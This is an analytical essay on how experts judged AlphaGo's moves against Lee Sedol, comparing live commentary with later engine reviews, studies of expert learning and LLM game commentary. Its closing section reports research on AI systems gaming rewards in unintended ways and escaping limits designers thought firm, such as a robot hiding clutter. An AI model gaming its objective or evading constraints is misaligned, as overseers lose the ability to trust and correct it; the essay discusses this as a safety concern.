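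If this analysis is right, the fight was going well for White until move 58. Redmond and other commentators had correctly seen that AlphaGo went wrong in that corner, but its failure to foresee the squeeze at move 48 would not fully explain why. Fan also thought the program had missed a better move, and called its choice foolish by the human standard of looking for the best one.

He then checked the program's data and found no collapse like the one in game four. AlphaGo's win rate had barely changed. In his view, White was by no means behind on the whole board, and the dead stones still had some use. At move 60, AlphaGo attached a stone at O17 in the upper right. Black would earlier have had a good answer there, but it no longer worked because White could now threaten to revive the dead stones by connecting to them along the edge. By move 68, White had shut Black into that corner and built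 a strong wall outside it.

Ormerod thought moves 48 to 58 had unnecessarily thrown away ko threats and aji, allowing Lee to take the lead. Fan, however, thought the aji that remained in the dead stones made move 60 possible. He suggested that this may have been the compensation AlphaGo was looking for, but he did not show that it had planned the sacrifice.

### The win rates beside the commentary

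The commentary gives AlphaGo's win rate at six points in the game, the fullest series for any of the Seoul games.

| Move | AlphaGo's win rate | Human judgments of about the same stage |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 56% | Nie Weiping, a leading Chinese professional, thought the opening favoured White |
| 48 to 59 | Barely changed; no figure given | White had made a mistake worth about five points (Redmond) |
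| 68 | Above 70% | Lee was pleased with his gains in the lower right (Fan) |
| 80 | 76% | Lee had just played over-cautiously (Ormerod) |
| 90 | 84% | White had regained equality (Ormerod) |
| 106 | 86% | Black faced a very difficult game (Fan) |
| 144 | 92% | Black 143 was too passive (many commentators) |

The widest gap is at move 90, when Ormerod considered the position level but AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was more than five in six. The difference between points and probabilities can explain some of this gap, but "level" means that neither side leads. Either Ormerod's judgment or AlphaGo's estimate was wrong, or Ormerod was using the word loosely.

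They also differ about how White got there. Ormerod wrote that AlphaGo recovered from behind and gained a slight advantage after move 90 with moves he called "unusual... but subtly impressive". In Fan's account, White was never behind and Lee made the decisive mistake. When AlphaGo attacked his invading stones at the top, Lee turned back to make an eye at move 79 instead of extending into the centre. Fan believed Lee would have extended in about nine games out of ten. He blamed the retreat mainly on Lee's sense of superiority after his unexpected gains in the lower right. If Fan was right, AlphaGo's apparent blunder helped it, because Lee judged the blunder much as the commentators did and thought he could play carefully.

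AlphaGo's evaluations matched some of the commentators' criticisms but not others. Some commentators thought Lee's invasion at move 69 went too deep, but AlphaGo would have played there too. Its analysis supported their criticism of Black 143 and rated the wedge they recommended as better, though it evaluated White as winning either way.

Commentators on air were still unsure who was winning long after the win rate had passed 80%. The British Go Association's report describes Lee as struggling but "a little ahead" after his invasion of the lower left, which began at move 107, and calls the rest of the middle game very close. Google said commentators went back and forth about who was ahead. Redmond found it hard to say when AlphaGo had been ahead or behind. Lee was about 2.5 points behind when he resigned at move 280, with only the smallest moves left to play.

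### What a steady win rate can prove

Fan's data does not settle the argument about the lower right. AlphaGo's win rate barely moved when the group died, but it had not moved at move 79 of game four either, and Hassabis himself called that move a mistake.

AlphaGo plays the best move its search has found, and its win rate reflects the value of that move. If the search overlooks a better move, the win rate never included the extra chances that move would have brought, so it doesn't fall when AlphaGo plays something else. Missing the strong connection at move 58 would have left the win rate level even if connecting would have won the game immediately. The data can show that AlphaGo's estimate already accounted for the group's death, but not that letting the group die was a good idea.

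If an error leaves AlphaGo worse off than its figures indicate, the figures should fall later, as they did within eight moves in game four. In game five, the published figures rise all the way from move 26 to move 144, and AlphaGo won. This is better evidence for Fan's view than the steady figures at move 58, but Lee's mistaken retreat at move 79 weakens it. If AlphaGo had fallen behind at move 58, that retreat could have repaired the damage before the search detected it.

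Robert Jasiek, an amateur who had been very dismissive of AlphaGo's reading in game four, published a count of the position after the squeeze, using his own method of positional judgement. He found that White had at least a small lead and called AlphaGo's strategy superb. He already knew that White had won, and he was one amateur disagreeing with several professionals. But he counted points on the board, so his result did not depend on AlphaGo's networks, which had been wrong two days earlier.

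## What later reviews by professionals and stronger programs found

Within about two years of the Seoul match, other programs besides AlphaGo were strong enough for players to use to check what commentators had said about the games. Volunteers and companies had built these programs using methods DeepMind had published. By 2019 one of them, ELF OpenGo, had beaten four leading professionals 20–0, according to its developer, Facebook AI (2019).

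### Two ways to review a finished game

A professional reviewing a finished game can spend an hour on one move. Fan and colleagues describe a dinner at which Nie Weiping explained to Fan why he thought White had the better opening in game five. Nie imagined removing four white stones and four black stones that roughly cancelled out. In what remained, Black had an extension that was too narrow and too many stones serving the same purpose. Fan objected that Black had gained a little from those exchanges, but he agreed with the conclusion. Commentators seldom have time for this kind of analysis on air because the next move could come at any moment.

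Reviewers also know who won, which is harder to correct for. Even knowing that a strong player chose a move can affect their verdict. Fan wrote that White 40 in game five surpassed everyone's imagination, but that they all agreed it was right once they had seen it. They may have been correct, but none of them had suggested the move beforehand.

An engine review has no stake in the result. The program searches the position before a move, chooses its own best move, and then evaluates the move that the player chose. The loss is

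$$\text{loss} = V(\text{program's move}) - V(\text{player's move}),$$

where *V* is either the win rate or the expected lead in points, for the player who is moving. KataGo, a free program much used for reviews, estimates both. Leela Zero, an earlier free program, gives only a win rate.

The two measures can give different results for the same move. In the invented cases below, a player gives up three points, and the win rates come from the bell-curve model used earlier for small leads.

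| Stage of the game | Lead before and after | Win rate before and after | Loss in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, much still open (*s* = 8) | 0, then −3 | 50%, then 35% | 15 percentage points |
| Ahead, much still open (*s* = 8) | 10, then 7 | 89%, then 81% | 8 or 9 percentage points |
| Ahead, nearly settled (*s* = 2) | 10, then 7 | Nearly 100% both times | Less than 0.1 |

All three moves would count as errors of the same size in a review that measures points, but by win rate the first would be a serious mistake and the third would not be listed at all. Points are therefore the better measure for checking whether a commentator was right to call a move slack, while win rate is better for judging whether the move endangered the game.

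Some reviews count how often a player played the program's first choice. Facebook AI did this for 87,000 professional games played between 1700 and 2018, and also recorded the largest drop in win rate in each game. The count is easy to make, but it is a crude measure of quality. During training, ELF OpenGo stopped getting better at predicting professionals' moves after less than a tenth of the total time, but its play kept getting stronger, so the agreement figure did not reflect its later improvement.

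### How the settings change the answer

The reply to Lee's wedge in game four depends heavily on the version of the program. AlphaGo answered at K10 in March 2016. *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a post by wineandgolover, reports that by the end of June Aja Huang had told an audience at Leiden University that the current version found the correct response. The poster had not been there and was asking for the slides. In 2018, however, a small version of Leela Zero also chose K10.

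The move a program recommends can also depend on how deeply it searches. *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero*, a forum post about that 2018 test, examined the program's logs for move 83. Leela Zero ranked L15 first for the first 1.7 million playouts (passes through the search tree), then switched to L14. A reviewer who stopped after a million playouts would have reported L15 as the best move, with no indication that the ranking was about to change.

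The komi setting matters most in close games. Black's margin on the board is normally odd, so lowering the komi from 7.5 to 6.5 cuts the margin Black needs from 9 points to 7, while lowering it again to 5.5 changes almost nothing. Ke Jie, playing Black, finished the first game in Wuzhen 7 points ahead on the board and lost because the komi was 7.5. A program left on 6.5, the usual komi in Japan and Korea, would have shown him winning at the end.

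The rules can change which move is best. KataGo Books, a site that publishes openings worked out by the program KataGo, shows a position in which Black has two equally good moves under Japanese rules but cannot play one of them under Chinese rules.

### Redmond's verdict within a day

Redmond was the first professional to review White 78, the wedge. He went over the key positions of game four with David Silver, Chris Maddison and Thore Graepel of DeepMind on Sunday night, and again with members of the team at breakfast on Monday. By the time he walked around Seoul with Garlock that day, he was convinced that the move did not work.

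Redmond had called move 78 brilliant after the game. Lee had won with it, so hindsight would normally have strengthened that opinion, and Redmond's change of mind makes this review more credible than most. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) had already reported that the move impressed the commentators and threw off the program, and most people still know the move that way.

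### The commentaries of September 2016

DeepMind's written commentaries cover the five games against Lee and three that AlphaGo played against itself shortly before the match. Fan wrote the text, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang supplied expert analysis, and the translators included members of DeepMind's team. The commentaries could draw on AlphaGo's assessments from the games, as the American Go E-Journal noted when they appeared.

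The method seems to have been fairly informal. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan mentions asking Gu and Zhou about an odd early exchange in one of the self-play games, and they told him it was unusual but lost nothing. For game five, he also asked Meng Tailing about the timing of an attachment. Meng told him that professionals had already researched the move and found that it could turn out badly if White played it too early.

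The commentaries are somewhat generous to AlphaGo, as might be expected since DeepMind published them. But Fan also criticized move 58 of game five and wrote that AlphaGo might have missed a chance to finish the game there.

The game-five commentary also comes closer than any other document to testing human opinions against a program's figures. AlphaGo's analysis gave mixed support to the criticisms of Black 69 and Black 143, and Fan gives two more comparisons. After the game, many professionals asked whether Lee should have turned at the point of White 22 instead of cutting with Black 21, and AlphaGo rated the turn higher. Nearly every commentary gave the same White reply to an alternative for Black 43. AlphaGo's planned reply was quieter, though Fan admits that the program might have changed its move.

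That makes two agreements and two disagreements, a more even record than the match's reputation suggests. But the sample is tiny, Fan chose it, and AlphaGo was one of the players.

### Redmond and Garlock return to game two

Redmond and Garlock went through game two again in a live broadcast on 17 May 2020, with viewers sending in questions. By then they had written a book, *AlphaGo to Zero: The Complete Games*. The American Go E-Journal's *LIVE TONIGHT* (2020) quotes the book as saying that to call move 37 shocking "would be an understatement". The journal's *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol Game 2, revisited, plus AlphaGo vs. The World* (2020) announced the release of the recording that June.

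*AlphaGo to Zero* reviewed the game slowly. Going by the timestamps in viewers' comments, it discussed the peep at move 15 about 50 minutes in and reached D14 at move 81 after more than an hour and a half. The most useful result was Redmond's case for Black in the lower-left fight, which Takao Shinji had judged clearly good for White.

Redmond may well be right, but he was explaining a fight four years after Black had won the game. He was probably also drawing on Go programs as well as human judgement. An official of the Korea Baduk Association told Facebook AI in 2019 that almost every competitive professional in Korea was using ELF OpenGo to analyze games. Professional taste had also changed. Zhou Ruiyang, who had worked on the 2016 commentaries, told DeepMind (2017) that after AlphaGo no move seemed impossible any more. By 2020 a professional could approve of a strange move without going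 against professional opinion.

### What the programs found

KataGo's analysis broadly supports move 37, the shoulder hit. In the review that AI Sensei published in December 2019, KataGo would have made one exchange first, but the review gives no figure for the loss in points or win rate. If the exchange would have been worth as much later, the loss was probably very small. A review that counted only first choices would still have listed move 37 as a disagreement.

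This is good evidence that P10 was a sound move, but weaker evidence that it was a great one, since the program might have rated several other moves almost as highly. KataGo uses the same general method as AlphaGo, so the two may share some mistakes.

No known engine review gives a figure for Black 167. A review that measured points could well support the commentators who thought it was a mistake, while one that measured win rate might show no loss, as in the last row of the invented example. Until someone publishes both figures, An Younggil's idea that such moves amount to a declaration of victory remains a plausible guess about this move.

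Program analysis differs most clearly from the popular verdict on White 78, the wedge. *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, a retrospective by the Go teaching site Go Magic, puts AlphaGo about ten points ahead before the move and still comfortably ahead after it. It cites modern analysis but doesn't name the program. AI Sensei reports the same result from KataGo but gives no figures.

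The 2018 Leela Zero test is older and used a weaker program, but its writer described each step. After move 77, Leela Zero gave Black a win rate above 80%. It then searched about 5 million playouts for White's best move without trying L11. That many playouts would have taken AlphaGo more than eight minutes at its speed in Seoul. The writer played L11 anyway. Playing Black, Leela Zero gave the same replies as AlphaGo until move 83, when it chose L14 instead of N8. Two copies of the program then finished the game at 2 million playouts a move, and Black won.

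The writer had expected White to win if the wedge was as good as people said, but the test shows that Black may still have been winning even after the wrong answer at K10. If so, AlphaGo lost the game with its later moves, as An had suspected when he named Black 105 as the losing move. The test doesn't show what happens after L10, the answer that Kim Myungwan found on air, because Leela Zero missed it just as AlphaGo had. It was also only one game between two copies of a program that had failed to consider L11, and they may have missed other strong moves for White too.

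Leela Zero kept choosing K10 even after a million playouts, more than AlphaGo could run in its minute or so. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it supports yoyoma's view that more thinking time would not have helped.

These reviews don't show that White 78 was a bad choice for Lee. Engines rate a move on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply, but Lee only needed AlphaGo to miss it. Solomon argued in apetresc's thread that the wedge was still Lee's best option because it was the most complicated move available and the most likely to cause a mistake. If Lee was ten points behind, the quiet moves that a program prefers would probably have lost the game slowly.

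Someone replying to the Leela Zero post recalled professionals saying during the live broadcast that L11 would have worked if White had first played G11. The commenter asked whether later analysis had confirmed this, but the replies don't settle the question.

There are no known evaluations by later programs of the fight from White 48 to White 58 in game five. Reviewing it with KataGo could show whether Redmond was right to blame move 48 or Fan was right to blame move 58.

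| Move | Popular verdict | Professional review | Program's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 2, Black 37 | Looked like a mistake, proved brilliant | Fan and colleagues: certain to go down in Go history | KataGo: one exchange first, then the same move |
| Game 2, Black 167 | Looked like a blunder, proved safe | An: such moves may declare victory | No known figure |
| Game 4, White 78 | A brilliant winning move | Redmond: did not work | KataGo: Black keeps a comfortable lead; Leela Zero: above 80% for Black before it |
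| Game 5, White 48 to 58 | A mistake, or perhaps a new idea | Fan and colleagues: move 58 missed a strong connection, but White was not behind | AlphaGo's own win rate barely moved; no later figure known |

Go Magic describes game one as comfortable for White from very early on. This supports Lee's account of an early mistake over Jiang Zhujiu's view that Lee had begun superbly, though some of White's comfort may have come from the komi.

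### Why an engine's verdict is not proof

The best programs are now far stronger than any commentator. A guest interviewed in *Go Lives*, published by Lantz, says the program FineArt wins about 90% of its casual online games against leading professionals while giving them a two-stone handicap, worth 18 or 19 points. When a professional's evaluation of an ordinary whole-board position differs from that of a program this strong, the program's is much more likely to be right.

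Programs are less reliable where one exact sequence decides everything. Beginners learn to read a ladder, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board, but ELF OpenGo never fully mastered it. Facebook AI explains that a search which picks moves by probability can easily miss one step of a long sequence. If it gives each correct move a probability of 95%, the chance of following 30 of them in a row is

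$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21.$$

Other failures are more specific. A post on the blog of Jane Street, a trading firm, describes a composed problem that defeated every modern program until KataGo's developer trained KataGo on that problem alone for a week, using 28 graphics processors. In a game published in FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 91% at move 248, but an opponent trained to exploit it captured a large group at move 273. *Analyzing KataGo*, a thesis from the University of Alberta, tested the program on endgame positions small enough for an exact solver, and KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of its matches against the solver. A related paper, *Analysing KataGo* (2024), reports that the top programs for the board game awari, which people had assumed were almost perfect, played a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

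KataGo deserves the most trust on moves like Move 37, which depended on whole-board judgement and not on a long forced sequence. It deserves less trust on the wedge and the game-five squeeze, which were tight local fights. Human analysts and KataGo independently reached the same conclusion about the wedge, so that verdict is about as secure as any on these games, but the verdict on the squeeze has not been confirmed in this way.

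### Which judgements people remember

AlphaGo made 517 moves in Seoul, and retellings of the match mention perhaps half a dozen. People tend to choose moves that experts doubted but that turned out well, because these make better stories than moves the experts were right to doubt.

Selective retelling can make commentators look much less accurate than they were. Suppose, hypothetically, that they criticized 40 of AlphaGo's moves and a strong program later upheld 25 of the criticisms, or about 62%. If people then retell six of the 15 rejected criticisms and only one of the 25 upheld ones, the commentators will be wrong in six of the seven famous cases.

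Some criticism of AlphaGo's play held up. Professionals found errors in its 2015 games against Fan Hui. Go Magic says modern programs also find missed exchanges and neglected urgent points in those games, and rate Fan's play above AlphaGo's in parts of the middle game.

Engine reviews of older games have also sometimes supported human opinion. In *Verdict on AI verdicts on old pros*, Fairbairn writes that the professional Ohashi Hirofumi was nervous about ruining past masters' reputations when he used the program Golaxy to assess them, but the program mostly confirmed those reputations. ELF OpenGo, however, rated another move above Honinbo Shusaku's "ear-reddening" move of 1846, probably the most celebrated move before move 37.

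No known published study has systematically compared the live commentary on AlphaGo's games with engine evaluations. Facebook AI's archive rates moves from a large number of human games, but it does not record what people thought of those moves at the time.

A fair count would have to use the full broadcasts, preferably in all four languages, and include every judgement of a move, including praise and correct predictions. Someone who had not seen the engine's figures would need to separate surprise from criticism. Reviewers would then need to run the engine with the right rules and komi, measure losses in points as well as win rate, apply a threshold for "mistake" set in advance, and check sharp fights with a second program or a deeper search.

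It would also need the moves that nobody criticized. If a program faulted 30% of the criticized moves but only 3% of the others, the criticism would have been a good guide to where the errors were, although the 30% figure alone would make the commentators look poor. Running the same count on Lee's moves would show whether the commentators judged AlphaGo's moves less accurately than his.

Recordings of Redmond and Garlock's live English commentary are still on YouTube. In 2020, one viewer found them jittery and jumpy, and asked whether they had been corrupted or edited. Anyone timing the remarks against the moves would first have to find out whether they had been.

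## What studies show about experts judging play stronger than their own

A count like that would show how often the commentators were wrong about AlphaGo's moves, but not why. At least five explanations fit some of the record, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar moves look bad | Experts criticize rare moves more than common moves of the same quality, and stop once they have seen the rare ones work | Doubt about who was ahead when the moves looked normal |
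| Professionals count points, while AlphaGo maximized its chance of winning | Mistaken criticism falls mainly on moves AlphaGo played when it was ahead | Move 37 of game two, played with most of the board still open |
| Live commentary leaves little time to read sequences | The same experts correct themselves when they have an hour | Moves that depend on the whole board, which no single sequence can settle |
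| Commentators expected a weaker opponent | Experts rate a move higher if they believe a champion played it | Doubt about who was ahead in game five, when AlphaGo had already won the match |
| A broadcaster has reason to keep a game sounding open | Commentators call a game close on air and decided in private | Calling a good move a mistake |

More than one of these reasons can make the same move hard to judge. Three would apply if the move was rare, the program had looked weak in October, and commentators had a minute to discuss it before the next move.

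### Unfamiliar moves

The largest body of evidence on unfamiliar moves comes from Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They took more than 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021, and compared each with KataGo's choice. Their quality score is 100% minus the loss in win rate, so a move that gives up three percentage points scores 97%. Average quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

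Shin and colleagues also marked one move in each game as novel: the first to produce a sequence not found in any earlier game in their database. Before the strong programs arrived, novel moves scored 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the move number. After they arrived, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which reduced the gap to 0.09.

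A professional who distrusted departures from precedent in March 2016 was right on average, but the gap was only 0.61 points, far too small to determine the value of any particular move. The figure also comes from moves that human professionals had invented, and AlphaGo chose its moves differently.

However, novelty in this sense is a poor measure of strangeness, because an ordinary-looking move is novel if nobody has played that exact sequence before. More than half of the novel moves came before move 10, and 99% of openings were new by move 21. Move 37 of game two would therefore almost certainly not have counted as novel, even if the database had included AlphaGo's games. The 60-move limit also leaves out many of the moves that people disputed in Seoul, including D14 and Black 167 in game two. Finally, the study measures what professionals played, which may differ from what they would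 say about someone else's move. Fan Hui, for example, approved of move 37 but thought no human would dare to play it.

Professional convention had been a fairly good guide for a long time. Dharna and colleagues quote Silver as saying that AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, rediscovered the standard corner sequences during its 40 days of training. It then dropped some of them in favor of its own sequences, which professionals now study. Experts may also have undervalued good moves when no computer was involved. Shin and colleagues noticed that the quality of the first ten moves seems to have risen slightly in the 1980s and then fallen again. They suggest that players may have found better openings and abandoned them without appreciating their value, but this is speculation based on a small rise in the data.

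### Whether professionals learned to judge or to copy

If experts misjudged the programs' moves because those moves were unfamiliar, experience with the programs should have improved their judgment. Professionals now play more like the programs. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann and colleagues (2022) describe a steep rise since 2017 in how often human and program choices agree, and suggest that people copy the programs' solutions and pass them on. This doesn't show that professionals' judgment has improved, because someone can copy a move without understanding it and would then be no better at judging other unfamiliar moves.

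Shin and colleagues tested whether memorization could explain their results. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the improvement remained when they removed these moves. Quality also improved for moves 21 to 50, when players almost always face a position they have never seen, and for replies to a move that differed from KataGo's choice. Because players might have taken some novel moves from programs, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record of earlier play, but this hardly changed the rise in novelty.

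Together these tests make pure copying unlikely. They don't entirely rule out a shared bias, because KataGo evaluated the moves and players had been studying with similar programs.

The timing of professional players' improvement suggests that watching AlphaGo was not enough to make them better. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of professional moves stayed about level until a free engine appeared in early 2017, nearly a year after the Seoul match. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years, and younger players gained more. The same review describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly while their peers did. Army service may also have left them less time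 for Go, but the result is consistent with the timing in Choi's study. Players seem to have needed a program they could use to test alternative moves. The commentators in Seoul could see AlphaGo's moves but could not use it to test others.

### Grandmasters with time to think

The best test of the time-pressure explanation comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a preprint, had already claimed that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people lack, and that people can learn it.

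The method starts from AlphaZero's search. At each step *t*, the program's network represents the position as a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers compared the line that AlphaZero preferred (*z*⁺) with an inferior line (*z*⁻) and looked for the simplest direction *v* that separated them:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \text{ for every } t.$$

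The researchers kept a candidate concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because human games seemed to contain the same information.

The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, without any explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

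| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero's move before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

These players were among the best in the world and had time to analyse each position in depth, but before the lesson they found the program's move a quarter of the time. Lack of time therefore can't be the only reason that experts fail to anticipate a stronger program. But this rate is weak evidence of how often they would find the program's moves in ordinary games, because the researchers chose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

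Failing to find a move is also different from condemning it. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, and AlphaZero's later queen sacrifice depended on that weakness, so the detour was not the waste of time it looks like. When the grandmasters saw AlphaZero's ideas, they called them "clever" and "very nice", and sometimes "not natural". Their response was closer to Fan's reaction to move 37 than to Takao's criticism of the lower-left fight.

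The improvement is less certain than it looks in the table. No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson, so the second set may simply have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. The reported standard error looks too small, because those counts imply one of at least 0.3 when it is calculated across concepts in the usual way. The gain would probably remain distinguishable from zero after that correction, but their description of the result as a "proof of concept" is about right.

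It is also unclear how far the result applies to Go in 2016. Chess grandmasters had about two decades of experience with programs stronger than themselves, which Go professionals lacked. The gap in strength between human and program was probably also larger in the chess study than in Lee's match against AlphaGo, where he won one game in five. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and the best humans below 3,900. A gap of 1,285 points gives the human about one win in 1,600 games. Few people can usefully assess play at that level. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, turned to a former world champion for the same reason.

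Schut and colleagues give move 37 as their main example of knowledge that only a machine had. That claim is too strong, because on the day of the game Jasiek could point to similar moves that Takemiya had played.

### Points, expectations and the broadcast

None of these studies tests whether commentators misjudged moves because they counted points. Shin's score uses win rate, so it doesn't penalize a safe move that gives points away, and players seldom have a lead worth protecting in the first 60 moves. The chess study offers only an analogy. AlphaZero gave up a queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a bishop and knight, together worth six, because it predicted a better position later.

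Experts who expect little of a program sometimes still recognize that it is playing well. In the second game of the 1997 match against Deep Blue, the computer's strong play astonished Kasparov and other grandmasters. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) describes how Kasparov accused IBM's team of cheating and maintained the charge for nearly 20 years. He recognized the strength of the play but doubted its source. In Seoul, that accusation was hard to make, and a few professionals suspected a relay error instead.

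High expectations can also mislead commentators. By game four, some wondered whether AlphaGo's bad moves were part of a deep strategy. An experiment could separate the effects of expectation and unfamiliarity by showing professionals the same moves, labelled half the time as a champion's and half the time as an amateur program's. These effects can't be separated in the Seoul broadcasts because the commentators' expectations and their familiarity with AlphaGo's style changed together from game to game.

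Sociologists have studied the broadcast itself. Sormani (2023), in *Interfacing AlphaGo*, used video to study how AlphaGo's move 37 reached the board and how the experts present responded, starting with an "ooh". He classes the "ooh" as a news receipt, a sound that acknowledges new information but doesn't yet evaluate the move. Sormani treats the match as a technology demonstration and argues that reports of "superhuman intelligence" depended on the work of the people who staged the match but left that work out. Mair, Brooker and colleagues (2021), in *Just what are we doing when we’re describing AI?*, examine the layers of commentary that built up around the same move and the trouble people had describing it.

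This kind of close observation can show what an audience saw and in what order, but not whether a commentator privately thought the game was over. The record contains little evidence that commentators kept describing games as undecided for the audience's sake. Jackson called game three lost at move 35, with most of the broadcast still to come, and Redmond's doubts in game five continued after it ended. Still, many beginners watched DeepMind's stream, and a host who expected them to leave early would have had some reason to stress how close the game was.

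### Programs that explain moves in words

AlphaGo gave no reasons for its moves, so commentators had to supply them. Language models can now comment on any position, and their commentary often reads well. *GameCommBench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of such commentary is true. Six general-purpose models commented on chess, Go, football, basketball and the video game League of Legends. The researchers split the analytical remarks into single claims and the logical links between them, then used another language model to check each claim and link against the state of the game.

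On average, 25% of the models' claims and links passed. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached 44%, and human commentary reached 78%. But 90% of the models' background remarks were relevant, so a viewer who judged the commentary by whether it seemed to fit the game would trust it too much.

The human figure is one of the few measurements of how accurate game commentary is. But it combines five games and doesn't separate remarks about players stronger than the commentator. The checking was also imperfect, and its results matched those of human annotators on 81% of the links.

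Longer reasoning helped some models more than others. On a sample of chess and Go positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 21% with minimal reasoning to 53% with the maximum, and GPT-5.4's rose from 25% to 36%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose only from 24% to 25%. Newer models may do better.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, went further and trained a language model, LoGos, to play Go while reasoning in words. They first trained it on 10 million positions that KataGo had analysed and 100,000 human comments, mixed with reasoning about mathematics and code. Then they let it practise choosing moves and rewarded the results. If it chose KataGo's favourite move, its reward was

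$$r = 1 - 0.1 \times \frac{10\,|\hat{w} - w|}{1 + 10\,|\hat{w} - w|},$$

where *ŵ* is the win rate that LoGos stated and *w* is KataGo's, both as fractions. An estimate that was wrong by ten percentage points still earned 0.95. Lower-ranked moves earned less, and an answer in the wrong format earned nothing.

The formula doesn't account for whether the explanation is true. LoGos could misdescribe a corner, choose the right move anyway and receive full marks. Accurate descriptions presumably help it find good moves, so training tends somewhat to correct errors, but only those that lead to worse moves. One published example sounds like a commentator's explanation and is about as hard to check. LoGos lists the stones in the upper left, considers R14, and prefers R8 because it "seems to offer more advantages", given White's investment in the lower right.

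LoGos plays far better than earlier language models, and Ma and colleagues compare it with human professionals. Its smaller version chose one of KataGo's candidate moves in 88.1% of 1,000 test positions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model they tested, did so in 34.3%. However, the test is lenient enough that a program that imitates beginners scored 67.4%.

Even a strong model of this kind would explain move 37 as Kierulf and Fan did, by working out afterwards what the stone was good for. Its explanation would not be a record of AlphaGo's reasons. It could still help a commentator, but an experiment would have to show that it did more than persuade. Professionals could rate good and bad moves from a stronger program, some with accurate explanations, some with fluent false ones and some with none. If false explanations raised the ratings of bad moves as much as accurate ones raised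 those of good moves, the explanations would be adding confidence without improving judgement.

### From move 37 to human oversight

Dharna and colleagues use AlphaGo to introduce a wider argument about safety. Their collection of 26 surprising results begins with programs that beat people by finding ideas they hadn't been taught, then turns to programs that earned high scores in ways their designers hadn't intended or escaped limits the designers thought were firm. They argue that the same process produces both. A program that searches for whatever earns the most reward may find move 37 or a fault in how people defined the reward. People who want the discoveries therefore need to be able to recognize the exploits.

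Go makes it unusually easy to tell them apart. DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win and rewarded it for winning, and the rules make it clear who has won. A strange move could be a mistake, but it could hardly satisfy the objective while defeating its purpose. Dharna and colleagues are more worried about tasks in which the reward captures only part of what people want. For example, a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter might hide things in the wrong cupboards. They recommend well-defined objectives, rigorous verification and scientific judgement by people.
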